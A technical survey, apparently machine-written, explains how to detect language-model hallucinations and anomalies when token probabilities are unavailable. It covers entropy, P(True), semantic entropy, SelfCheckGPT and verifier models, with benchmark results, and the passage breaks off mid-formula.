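# Hallucination and anomaly monitors that work without token probabilities

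## What output monitors read, and what is missing without token probabilities

Large language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they write fluent text that is false or that the given source does not support. An output monitor gives each output a risk score while the system is in use, without knowing the right answer. For example, a company might use one to send a customer-service assistant's riskiest replies to a person before they go out. Some monitors look for hallucinations. Others look for anomalies, which are inputs or outputs unlike the reference data used to fit the monitor. An anomaly may be harmless.

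Many monitors use only the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote. The model has already computed these probabilities when it writes the answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) notes that using them therefore adds no delay or cost, but that many commercial interfaces do not return them. Some newer models generate continuous vectors and never compute a probability for their text. Without token probabilities, a monitor has to use something else, such as repeated answers to the same prompt, the finished text or the model's internal vectors.

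### From scores to probabilities

A token-based language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes one score, called a logit, for every token in that vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The resulting probabilities are positive and add up to 1. The system picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and starts the next step, so each token's probability is conditional on the text before it. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it is often more convenient to use their logarithms, called log-probabilities, which can be added instead of multiplied.

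Token entropy measures how spread out the distribution is at one step:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Their terms in the entropy sum (−p ln p) are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to about 0.80 nats, the unit used with the natural logarithm. The entropy would be 0 if one token had all the probability and 1.10 if all three were equally likely. The entropy at a step is the same whichever token the system then picks.

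Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens the model picked. For a four-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the negative log-probabilities are 0.11, 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30. Their average is 0.83, and the exponential of that is about 2.3. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens.

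Perplexity averages over all tokens, so one improbable date in a long paragraph hardly changes it. If one token in a 100-token answer has probability 0.1 and the rest have 0.9, the perplexity is 1.14, compared with 1.11 if every token had 0.9. Some monitors therefore use the maximum negative log-probability, which depends only on the least likely token.

### How to score the monitor itself

The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen bad output as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

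AUROC summarizes performance across all alarm thresholds, but an operator has to choose one. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is closer to what the operator needs to know. The operator sets the threshold so that the monitor flags, say, 1% of good outputs, then measures what share of bad outputs it flags.

Two monitors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of bad outputs at a low false-positive rate. Suppose one monitor ranks 60% of the bad outputs above every good output and scatters the other 40% at random among the good ones. Its AUROC is 0.80, and at a 1% false-positive rate it catches about 60% of the bad outputs. A second monitor's scores for good and bad outputs form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, with the bad outputs scoring somewhat higher. With the same AUROC and false-positive rate, it catches about 13%. If 20 answers in 1,000 are false, the second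 monitor catches two or three of them and raises about ten false alarms. Hallucination papers mostly report AUROC, so their results often don't show how well a monitor would work at a false-positive rate low enough for practical use.

### Entropy as a sign of hallucination

Token-entropy detectors assume that entropy is higher when the training data and the context don't determine the next token, because the model spreads probability across many candidates instead of concentrating it on a few.

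A current example is the Calibrated Entropy Score, which Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, propose. A human expert or another model first labels a set of answers, and the method keeps the ones without hallucinations. It pools all their token entropies into a reference curve $\hat F_0$, which gives, for any entropy value, the share of those tokens at or below it. For a new answer, the method looks up the mean entropy $\bar h$ and the maximum entropy $h_{\max}$ on that curve and takes the geometric mean of the two results:

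$$\mathrm{CES} = \sqrt{\hat F_0(\bar h)\cdot \hat F_0(h_{\max})}$$

If the mean falls at 0.80 on the curve and the maximum at 0.99, the score is 0.89. The score includes the maximum to catch a single uncertain token that an average would obscure. A variant builds the curve from all the answers without labelling them, which works as long as hallucinations are fairly rare.

Villani and colleagues tested the score on ten models and eight question-answering datasets, with 500 answers for each model-dataset pair, and used GPT-4.1-nano to judge which answers were hallucinations. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the AUROC of the label-free variant ranged from 0.57 to 0.79 across datasets, compared with 0.57 to 0.78 for plain perplexity. The advantage is small, and the method's figures may be slightly too high because the same 500 answers were used to build the reference curve and to compute the AUROC. The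 signal is also weak, since in the median case the entropy curves of faithful and hallucinated answers were never more than about 10 percentage points apart.

Villani and colleagues also prove that the error rates fall exponentially as answers get longer, assuming that the token entropies in an answer are independent draws. This guarantee is loose at ordinary lengths. For an answer of 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 32,000 and a cut-off half a nat above the average for faithful answers, the bound guarantees only that the false-positive rate is below 0.63. They acknowledge that the score loses power on answers under ten tokens. The score also has no power when hallucinated answers have the same entropies as faithful ones, which can happen when a model learned from incorrect data.

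### Odd text, unfamiliar situations and falsehood

Operators can use the same probabilities to look for anomalies. In a likelihood-based out-of-distribution check, they collect the perplexities of ordinary traffic, set a limit, and flag anything beyond it. Perplexity-based hallucination detectors use the same arithmetic. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, takes its perplexity detector from earlier work on out-of-distribution detection. The two uses are easy to confuse but should be kept separate.

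A low token probability means that the wording was unlikely under the model. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is ordinary English and a common mistake, so a model may well give it a high probability, while a correct sentence containing a rare surname or chemical formula can get a low one. A detector of unusual text therefore catches falsehoods only to the extent that false text is also unusual. Unfamiliar situations are a separate category, since a medical assistant asked about tenancy law is outside its usual range but may still answer correctly.

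In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 Chat 70B which sector of construction covers refineries and power plants. The sampled answers all named the industrial sector but in different words, so entropy computed over the exact wordings was high and marked a correct answer as a hallucination. Another problem is that entropy totaled over an answer depends on the answer's length (*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, 2026).

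Farquhar and colleagues also separate two kinds of error that need different monitors. A confabulation is a hallucination that changes arbitrarily from one sample to the next. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes answers KRAS G12D. Uncertainty can reveal a confabulation because the model's probability is split between the answers. It helps little with an error learned from training data, which the model repeats every time and may produce with high probability.

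### Asking the model: P(True)

Another way to use token probabilities is to have the model assess its own answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method as P(True). The model receives the question, its proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the monitor reads the probability that the model outputs option A next. Unlike perplexity, which is based on the probability of the answer's wording, P(True) is the probability of a judgement about the answer.

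The Anthropic team tried this on models of up to 52 billion parameters. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated (its values did not match how often the answers were right) and was typically near 50%. Adding examples improved the calibration. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them improved its judgement markedly on short-answer tasks, and less on long answers such as code. Farquhar and colleagues later compared methods across 30 combinations of model and task. P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.698, against 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings, so the extra question helped very little there.

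The method remains a popular baseline, according to *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026), but its results depend on details that look trivial. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examines a maintained software library whose prompt offers options A and B while its code reads the probability of the word "True". That probability depends on both how likely the model is to reply with "True" or "False" at all and which of the two it favours. In one tested case, the model's preference between the two words alone separated correct from incorrect answers with a score of 0.674, while the combined probability ranked correct answers below incorrect ones.

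A better way of reading out P(True) may not make it reliable either. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a study of long-form scientific questions, finds that many models give a P(True) close to 1.0 almost regardless of the answer, with no meaningful correlation with correctness. Despite its name, P(True) should probably count as just one more uncertain signal.

The method is useful in practice because it can work without token probabilities. The interface to GPT-4 did not return them when Farquhar and colleagues ran their tests, so they asked the model the yes-or-no question ten times at temperature 1, which samples from the model's unaltered distribution, and used the share of "yes" answers as the estimate. With only ten samples, the estimate is coarse. If the true probability is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.16.

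### Three ways for the probabilities to be missing

"No token probabilities" can describe three rather different situations, and a workaround for one may be useless in another.

Some providers withhold the token probabilities their models compute. This is a commercial decision and can change. GPT-4's interface, for example, began to return probabilities after Farquhar and colleagues had run their experiments. Users can also recover some of the missing information. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests sampling many generations and estimating the entropy from how often each next token appears.

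Some interfaces offer a setting called logit bias, which adds a chosen constant to one token's logit and can be used to test a hidden probability. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, show how this works when the model must reply with one of two single tokens and always outputs the likelier one. To learn whether the probability of "true" is at least 0.8, the user subtracts 1.39 (the log-odds of 0.8) from its logit. If the model still outputs "true", the probability is at least 0.8. Ten such queries, each halving the remaining range, would locate the probability to within about 0.001. Plaud and colleagues use only one query per example because they want to measure calibration over a whole dataset with few queries. A monitor with a fixed alarm threshold also needs only one query per example.

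**Probabilities that are impractical to compute.** Here the user can request as many outputs as they like, but the model has no practical way to evaluate the probability of a given text. The interface is not hiding a probability that the user could recover, and there are no token logits to bias. Counting repeated outputs cannot estimate the probability of a long text. The four-token answer above has a probability of 0.036, so it would appear about once in 28 samples. A 100-token answer with the same perplexity has a probability of about $10^{-36}$, and nobody will see it twice. Counting does work when there are few possible outcomes, such as yes and no, or a handful of distinct meanings. A monitor that needs only samples is likelihood-free, and that property matters most in this situation.

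**Probabilities for the final answer only.** When a model does its intermediate work in vectors and then writes its answer in tokens, a monitor can compute perplexity and entropy for the answer but not for the steps that led to it. Even the answer's probabilities may be less informative than they look. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that final-answer log-probabilities can be heavily saturated after a long reasoning trace, because by then the answer follows almost automatically from the text before it. The study addressed this by interrupting the reasoning, requesting a one-token answer and reading the probabilities of the options at that point. The same saturation seems plausible for a model that reasons in vectors, but the study provides no direct evidence of it because its models reasoned in tokens.

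Which situation applies depends on how the model generates. A continuous generator is a model that produces vectors at each generating step and turns them into tokens afterwards or only at the end.

- Vector-by-vector models predict the next vector where an ordinary model predicts the next token. In CALM, which Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, each vector stands for a chunk of several tokens. A softmax needs a finite list of candidates and the possible vectors form no such list, so the probability of a text is out of reach although sampling is easy.
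- Embedding-space diffusion models start from random noise and turn it, over several steps, into token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens. Flow models work along similar lines. The probability of the finished text would have to take in every noise pattern that could have led to it, so at best designers can bound or estimate it.
- Latent reasoning models feed hidden vectors back into themselves as intermediate reasoning and then write the answer in tokens. They have probabilities for the final answer only.

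Masked diffusion models are a borderline case. They fill in masked positions over several steps, using a distribution over tokens at each position, so they have token probabilities. But each probability depends on which positions the model had already filled, and the probability of the whole text would be a sum over every sequence of steps that could produce it.

### What each monitor needs

Li and colleagues sort 16 hallucination detectors by whether they need access to text alone, probabilities, or internal signals such as hidden states, the vectors inside the model as it processes text. The table below groups monitors in a similar way, with a separate row for those that read one finished text, and adds what each monitor looks for. Semantic entropy measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning, and SelfCheckGPT checks whether other samples support or contradict the answer.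 A verifier model is a second model that judges a finished answer. Reference-model perplexity is the perplexity that a separate token-based model assigns to text it did not write. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a hidden state lies from the average of reference data, adjusted for how much those data vary in each direction.

| What the monitor needs | Falsehood | Odd text | Unfamiliar situation |
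|---|---|---|---|
| The generator's token probabilities | Token entropy; Calibrated Entropy Score; P(True) read directly | The generator's own perplexity | Likelihood-based out-of-distribution check |
| Repeated samples | Semantic entropy (counting version); SelfCheckGPT; P(True) by counting | – | – |
| Finished text | Verifier model; the model's stated confidence | Reference-model perplexity | – |
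| Hidden states or generated vectors | Classifiers trained on labelled answers | Distance to valid token embeddings | Mahalanobis distance |

An entry under "falsehood" means that people use the monitor to find false answers, though most of these monitors measure uncertainty or disagreement rather than checking facts. Without token probabilities, the monitors in the first row can't be used. Those in the middle two rows still work with text-only access, where the user can request outputs repeatedly but sees neither probabilities nor hidden states. Those in the last row require access to the model's internals, which an outside customer rarely has.

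For models that generate tokens, detectors perform only somewhat worse without token probabilities. Li and colleagues ran their detectors on 17 datasets, with GPT-4o-mini labelling the answers. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the text-only detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.661, those that use probabilities 0.665 and those that use internal signals 0.659. The gap was wider on Qwen3-8B, where the averages were 0.606, 0.646 and 0.650 in the same order. Individual detectors varied widely. On the Llama model, one hidden-state detector, MIND, reached 0.755 and another, CCS, only 0.567. Among the text-only methods on that model, the model's stated confidence scored 0.580, while methods that compare five sampled answers scored between 0.679 and 0.693. Sampling is also the main expense, because each sample is another full generation. The benchmark covers only models that generate tokens, so it doesn't show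 how well these detectors would work on a continuous generator.

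## Comparing repeated answers from a model that returns only text

The simplest case is an ordinary token-based model behind an interface that returns only text. The user can still ask the same question several times and compare the answers. If the model gives three different years for one event, at least two are wrong, and a monitor can detect the disagreement without a record of the correct year.

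### Which services return log-probabilities

In late 2026, several leading commercial models return no log-probabilities. At OpenAI, access depends on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. According to OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove any request for log-probabilities unless they set the effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't support that value, so they return no log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, which implies that they can return log-probabilities when they answer without reasoning. OpenAI still lists the option on its reference page *Create chat completion*, with up to 20 alternative tokens at each position, but warns that support differs between models.

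Some models return only part of the distribution. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users who tested GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 got the log-probability of each token the model picked. Requests for two or more alternatives worked on GPT-5.1 but failed on the three newer models tested, though one user later got alternatives from GPT-5.4. A monitor can compute perplexity from the picked tokens, but it needs the alternatives to compute token entropy.

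Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models with OpenAI's software. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the service ignores requests for log-probabilities made this way and always leaves that response field empty. It also ignores logit bias, so developers can't use this route to test a hidden probability by shifting a token's logit.

*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI platform. About a year later, J_Kvt reported on Google's developer forum that the newer models returned none, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). The reply said that 3.X models no longer return them and that this was intentional. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported losing them on version 2.5 as well.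 Forum posts are weaker evidence than documentation, but a monitor that depends on Gemini's log-probabilities could stop working with little notice.

Providers also restrict how users sample. Newer OpenAI models reject the option that requests several answers at once, and Anthropic's compatibility route allows one answer per request, so ten samples take ten requests. On that route, Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1, and the service caps higher values at 1. OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting when using GPT-6 models with reasoning. Users can still sample repeatedly under these restrictions, but they can't adjust how much the answers vary.

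### SelfCheckGPT: checking one answer against the others

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) introduced an early text-only method in *SelfCheckGPT*. The system produces the answer it intends to deliver and then samples several more answers to the same prompt. The monitor splits the main answer into sentences and compares each sentence with every sample. In one version, a classifier trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text supports or contradicts another, estimates the probability that the sample contradicts the sentence. The risk score of sentence $r_i$ is the average over the $N$ samples $y_1, \dots, y_N$:

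$$S(r_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(\text{contradiction} \mid r_i, y_n)$$

Suppose the sentence gives a birth year, and the classifier puts the probability of contradiction at 0.9 for six samples and 0.1 for the other four. The score is then 0.58. A neighbouring sentence about the person's profession might score 0.1, so a reviewer can see which part of a paragraph is doubtful. Another version uses BERTScore, a similarity measure based on token embeddings. It finds the closest sentence in each sample and raises the risk score when that match is poor.

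Manakul, Liusie and Gales tested the method on passages GPT-3 had written about people. It detected false sentences better than scores based on GPT-3's own token probabilities did. This was an early sign that comparing repeated answers can reveal errors at least as well as the token probabilities of a single answer. However, GPT-3 made far more factual errors than current models, and a method can look better when errors are frequent and vary from sample to sample.

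### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty*, and Farquhar and colleagues extended it a year later. The method groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. Different phrasings of one correct answer therefore don't raise the entropy, as they would if it were computed over exact wordings.

The monitor first samples several answers, often ten, at a temperature high enough for them to vary. It then tests whether pairs of answers mean the same thing. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The summit took place in Paris" entails "The summit took place in France", but not the other way round. Two answers count as equivalent only if each entails the other in the context of the question. A test in one direction would treat the precise answer and the vague one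 as equivalent, even though the model may be reliable about the country but not the city. A natural language inference classifier or a suitably prompted general language model can test for entailment.

The first answer starts a cluster. The monitor compares each later answer with one member of every existing cluster, adds it to the first cluster that matches in both directions, and starts a new cluster if none matches. Ten answers take 18 entailment checks if they all agree and 90 if they all differ. The result can depend on the order of the answers, because a judge may match A with B and B with C but not A with C.

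The last step is the entropy of the clusters. For $K$ clusters, with $\hat p(C_k)$ as the estimated probability of cluster $C_k$:

$$SE = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat p(C_k)\ln \hat p(C_k)$$

In the discrete version, $\hat p(C_k)$ is the share of answers in the cluster. Suppose a user asks a model ten times what year a bridge opened. The model answers 1932 six times, 1930 three times and 1923 once. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their terms in the sum are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so the semantic entropy is about 0.90 nats. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

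Semantic entropy gives one score per question, so the score is 0.90 whether the system delivers 1932 or 1923. SelfCheckGPT scores the delivered answer. If the classifier is certain about every contradiction, 1932 scores 0.4, because four of the ten samples contradict it, and 1923 scores 0.9. This difference can matter a good deal when a system delivers one ordinary sample instead of the majority answer.

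### Counting answers or weighting them

The original version of semantic entropy uses the model's probability for each sampled answer, usually adjusted for answer length. It adds up the probabilities within each cluster and divides each sum by the total for all clusters. Suppose the adjusted probabilities in the bridge example are 0.8 for each answer of 1932, 0.4 for each answer of 1930 and 0.2 for 1923. The cluster sums are 4.8, 1.2 and 0.2, which give shares of 0.77, 0.19 and 0.03, and the entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.63 nats. The weighted version treats the model as more certain because the rarer answers also had low probabilities.

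A user who sees only text has to estimate the probability of each meaning by counting how often it appears in repeated answers. Likely meanings appear more often, but a small sample gives a noisy estimate and can miss rare meanings entirely. A meaning with a probability of 0.1 is missing from 35% of ten-answer samples, so a score of zero doesn't show that the model has only one answer.

Counting also produces few distinct scores. Ten answers have only 42 possible combinations of cluster sizes, and five answers have only seven. An operator who wants to flag 1% of good outputs may have to choose between a threshold that flags none of them and one that flags 8%. The weighted version has fewer ties because the answer probabilities vary continuously.

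One correction for meanings that the sample missed, the Good–Turing correction, multiplies the number of clusters by $N/(N-n_1)$, where $n_1$ is the number of clusters with a single answer. In the bridge example, this raises the estimate from 3 meanings to 3.3. If all ten answers agree, there are no single-answer clusters and the estimate stays at 1, so the correction doesn't help in the case where it would be most useful to a monitor.

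### Why repeated errors score zero

If all ten answers give the same false year, they form one cluster and the semantic entropy is zero, just as it is for ten identical correct answers. SelfCheckGPT has the same limit because no sample contradicts the main answer in either case.

More samples wouldn't solve this. Suppose one model names Sydney as Australia's capital 95% of the time and Canberra otherwise, while another gives the same two answers with the percentages reversed. As the number of samples grows, the semantic entropy of both models approaches 0.20 nats, because the formula uses only the sizes of the clusters and not which answer is true.

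Consistency checks work much better for confabulations. If a model splits evenly between two answers, as might happen in the sotorasib example, all ten samples agree only about once in 512 attempts, so the monitor nearly always detects some disagreement. The method's usefulness therefore depends on the share of a model's errors that are confabulations. A second model can expose a repeated error if it didn't learn the same mistake. A generator that always returns the same output needs added noise to produce different answers to compare.

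Disagreement can also occur without any error. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, give the example of a question about how many jurors sit in a criminal trial. The accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15, because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model may therefore give several different correct answers, which results in high semantic entropy. The monitor would raise a false alarm, although a sensible response to the alarm might be to ask the user which country they mean.

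### From the early results to OpenHalDet

In the 2024 study, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, about 0.09 higher than P(True) on the same combinations of model and task. Most of the answers were about a sentence long.

Farquhar and colleagues used the discrete version for biographies written by GPT-4. They split each biography into factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled new answers to those questions and computed the entropy over these answers and the original claim. This method had a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. The experiment doesn't show how much worse the discrete version is than the weighted version, which they couldn't run on the same biographies without GPT-4's token probabilities.

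Semantic entropy did much worse in OpenHalDet, the 2026 benchmark of 16 detectors. Li and colleagues sampled five answers per input at temperature 1 and gave the same samples to every detector that needed them. They excluded refusals and used a version of semantic entropy that needs probabilities. The table shows AUROC for answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first three methods need only text.

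| Method | Question answering | Answers from retrieved text | Summaries | Mathematics | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction | 0.737 | 0.713 | 0.644 | 0.810 | 0.665 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 0.729 | 0.700 | 0.615 | 0.734 | 0.788 |
| Overlap in wording | 0.657 | 0.599 | 0.568 | 0.747 | 0.626 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.513 | 0.521 | 0.509 | 0.602 |
| Perplexity of one answer | 0.760 | 0.708 | 0.644 | 0.783 | 0.832 |

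On the mathematics problems, semantic entropy was close to chance, while SelfCheckGPT reached 0.810 with the same five samples. A likely reason is that the models wrote out their reasoning. Two long solutions seldom entail each other in every detail, even when they reach the same result, so correct answers may end up in separate clusters just as incorrect ones do. Extracting the final result before clustering should help, but the monitor then has to locate that result in the output. Semantic entropy also scores the question rather than the delivered answer, which is a worse fit when the benchmark labels individual answers.

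The best comparison method depends on the task. SelfCheckGPT's contradiction version performed best among the text-only methods on mathematics, but it did much worse than the BERTScore version on tool use, where the outputs are structured calls to software. This may be because the contradiction version uses an inference classifier, and such classifiers learn mainly from ordinary sentences.

Perplexity needs only one answer, and it matched or beat the best text-only method in three of the five columns, though its lead was large only on tool use. For question answering on Qwen3-8B, the contradiction version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.626, perplexity 0.666 and P(True) 0.769. A user who sees only text could recover some of P(True)'s advantage with its counting version.

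### What a text-only user gives up

Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY measured the value of token probabilities more directly by adding them to repeated answers. They tested 13 methods with GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B on seven datasets, including general questions, summaries of financial texts and amounts on handwritten cheques. For each text question, they sampled ten answers at temperature 1. Of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, 26 were usable.

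They used the discrete version of semantic entropy but replaced the entailment test with embeddings. A separate model turns each answer into a vector, and an answer joins a cluster if the cosine similarity between its vector and that of the cluster's first answer meets a cut-off. They chose the cut-off for each dataset on separate validation data, and it ranged from 0.80 to 0.95.

This procedure gave many false answers a score of zero because all the samples for the question fell in one cluster. This happened for between 39% (on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions) and 99% (on the financial summaries) of the questions the models answered falsely. Only a threshold of zero would flag these questions, and it would flag every other question too. With any higher threshold, semantic entropy could catch at most 61% of the false answers on AmbigQA and 1% on the financial summaries.

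However, not all of these are repeated errors. The correct answer to one finance question was "December 15, 2022", and a false answer changed only the year, to 2021. Two such answers can have embeddings so similar that they share a cluster, although a good entailment test would separate them because the dates contradict each other. Because the clustering can group different answers together, the 99% probably overstates how often the models repeated exactly the same false claim.

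Graded methods avoid this problem by keeping the degree of similarity. Kernel Language Entropy computes an entropy from a matrix of similarities between answers, and Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy uses the similarity of each answer to its nearest neighbours. Pawar and colleagues tested a related measure, Von Neumann entropy, which scales the similarity matrix so that its eigenvalues add up to 1 and then computes their entropy. If similarities are 1 within a cluster and 0 between clusters, the nonzero eigenvalues equal the share of answers in each cluster, and the bridge example again gives 0.90 nats. For two answers with a similarity of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05, and the entropy is 0.20. Clustering the same two answers gives an entropy of 0 with a cut-off of 0.85 and 0.69 with a cut-off of 0.95.

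Three of the other methods combine the samples with token probabilities. TopK adds the average token entropy of the answers to the variance of their average log-probabilities:

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i + \mathrm{Var}(\bar\ell_1, \dots, \bar\ell_N)$$

Here $H_i$ is the mean token entropy of answer $i$, computed from the alternatives the interface returns, and $\bar\ell_i$ is its mean log-probability. CoCoA multiplies the negative log-probability of the delivered answer by its average dissimilarity to the samples. The product is high only when the answer is both improbable and unlike the samples. Stacked is a classifier trained on both kinds of signal, which requires examples of answers labelled true or false.

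The table gives AUROC on GPT-5.4. The last column shows the best of the eight methods that use token probabilities.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy, discrete | Von Neumann entropy | Best with token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 (TopK) |
| AmbigQA | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.670 (CoCoA) |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.694 (CoCoA) |
| HotpotQA, questions that combine several facts | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.720 (Stacked) |
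| SQuAD, answers taken from a passage | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 (TopK) |
| Questions on long documents | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.725 (CoCoA and Stacked) |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 (TopK) |

Token probabilities added a median of 0.05 to the better text-only score in each row. They added almost 0.2 on the finance questions and on SQuAD, where answers are short and one wrong detail makes them false. On the financial summaries, Von Neumann entropy scored higher than any method that used probabilities. It also scored 0.26 higher there than discrete semantic entropy, which used the same similarities. This confirms that the samples contained differences that clustering had discarded.

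These figures probably overstate the loss for a text-only user, because the last column shows the best of eight methods, chosen after the results were known. The datasets are also small, with at most 200 questions each and only 30 for the long documents. On every dataset, the leading method's confidence interval overlapped with at least one other method's. Over all 26 combinations, though, a text-only method came first only once. The performance of Von Neumann entropy also depended heavily on the model. On the financial summaries it scored 0.468 with GPT-4.1-mini, slightly worse than chance.

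Even limited access to probabilities was useful. GPT-5.4 returned a log-probability only for the picked token at each position, so the entropy term in TopK was zero and the method used only the variance in average log-probability between answers. TopK still had the highest score on three datasets. In a separate test on the finance questions, returning three candidate tokens per position instead of one raised the average AUROC of the Stacked classifiers from 0.634 to 0.741. On SQuAD, the same change made almost no difference.

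Raising the temperature makes answers vary more, but it doesn't reliably improve detection. On HotpotQA, the share of questions whose answers formed a single cluster fell from 89% to 79% as the temperature rose. The Stacked classifiers did best there at 1.2, the highest setting, with an average AUROC of 0.706. On AmbigQA, their average AUROC was highest at a temperature of 0.5, where it reached 0.700, and fell to 0.461 at 1.2. These results suggest that being unable to adjust the temperature, as on services that fix it, hurts detection more on some tasks than on others.

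Token probabilities also help detect repeated errors, but only partly. Among questions whose samples formed one cluster, the median TopK score was higher for false answers than for correct ones on six of the seven datasets. But 21% to 56% of the false answers in this group, depending on the dataset, scored below the median correct answer. The model gave these false answers consistently and with high token probabilities, so neither signal marked them as risky.

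## Verifier models that read the finished answer

A monitor can catch errors that a generator repeats if the monitor uses information the generator lacks. A verifier model does this by checking the finished answer against a source document or what it learned in its own training. It needs only text, so an operator can run it on any generator's output, although its accuracy may depend on the kind of text.

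### Checking an answer against a source

An entailment checker takes a source text and an answer, and outputs a score for how well the source supports the answer. It suits summaries and answers drawn from retrieved documents. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, describes a typical version. A language model splits the answer into $N$ separate claims. For each claim $c_j$, the checker finds the most relevant passage $e_j$ in the source, and a natural language inference classifier estimates the probability that the passage entails the claim. The risk score is one minus the average:

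$$S = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} P(\text{entailment} \mid e_j, c_j)$$

If three claims have entailment probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, the score is 0.35. As with perplexity, the average can hide a single error in a long answer, so an operator may prefer the lowest probability.

A general language model can do the same job. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash received an article and its summary, and had to return an explanation and the exact words of the first unsupported passage, or "none". This shows a reviewer where one problem is, but the summary may contain others.

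These checkers test whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, so they pass a claim copied from a mistaken source and fail a true claim that the source doesn't mention. If there is no source, the system can search for evidence first, but then the result also depends on what the search finds.

### Judging an answer without a source

A language-model judge takes the question and the proposed answer and returns a verdict. Bouchard and Chauhan prompt the judge to reply "Correct", "I am not sure" or "Incorrect", and convert these replies to confidence scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. The judge can be a different model or the generator itself in a new conversation. With only three possible scores, the alarm threshold is even harder to adjust than with semantic entropy computed by counting.

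A judge can also be trained for one generator. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes APRICOT, which predicts confidence from the question and the generated text. Its training groups similar questions and uses the generator's share of correct answers in each group as the target confidence. A new generator would have different success rates, so the operator would probably have to collect new labels and retrain the judge.

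### Comparing answers from two models

A monitor can give a second model the original question and compare the two models' answers, instead of asking the second model for a verdict. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in detail in *Verify when Uncertain*. Their method samples ten answers from each model, so it needs more than the finished text. A simpler version could compare the verifier's answers with the delivered answer alone.

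They first estimated how well self-consistency, the agreement among one model's own answers, could work at best. An inference classifier scored how strongly each of the ten answers entailed each of the others, which gave a ten-by-ten matrix. Semantic entropy and several related methods each turn this matrix into one score in a different way. The simplest method is mean pairwise distance, one minus the average entry.

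Xue and colleagues then trained a graph neural network, which is suited to pairwise relations, to predict hallucinations from the matrix. On two datasets and three generators, the best existing method did almost as well as the network, so a better formula for the same matrix would probably add little. The network's performance is an estimate of the limit, since a different network might do better, and it doesn't account for information in the answers that the matrix leaves out.

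To go further, they added a second matrix that compares the generator's answers $a_j$ with the verifier's answers $b_k$. With $E$ as the entailment score and $m$ as the number of answers from each model, the distance between the models is:

$$D_{\text{cross}} = 1 - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} E(a_j, b_k)$$

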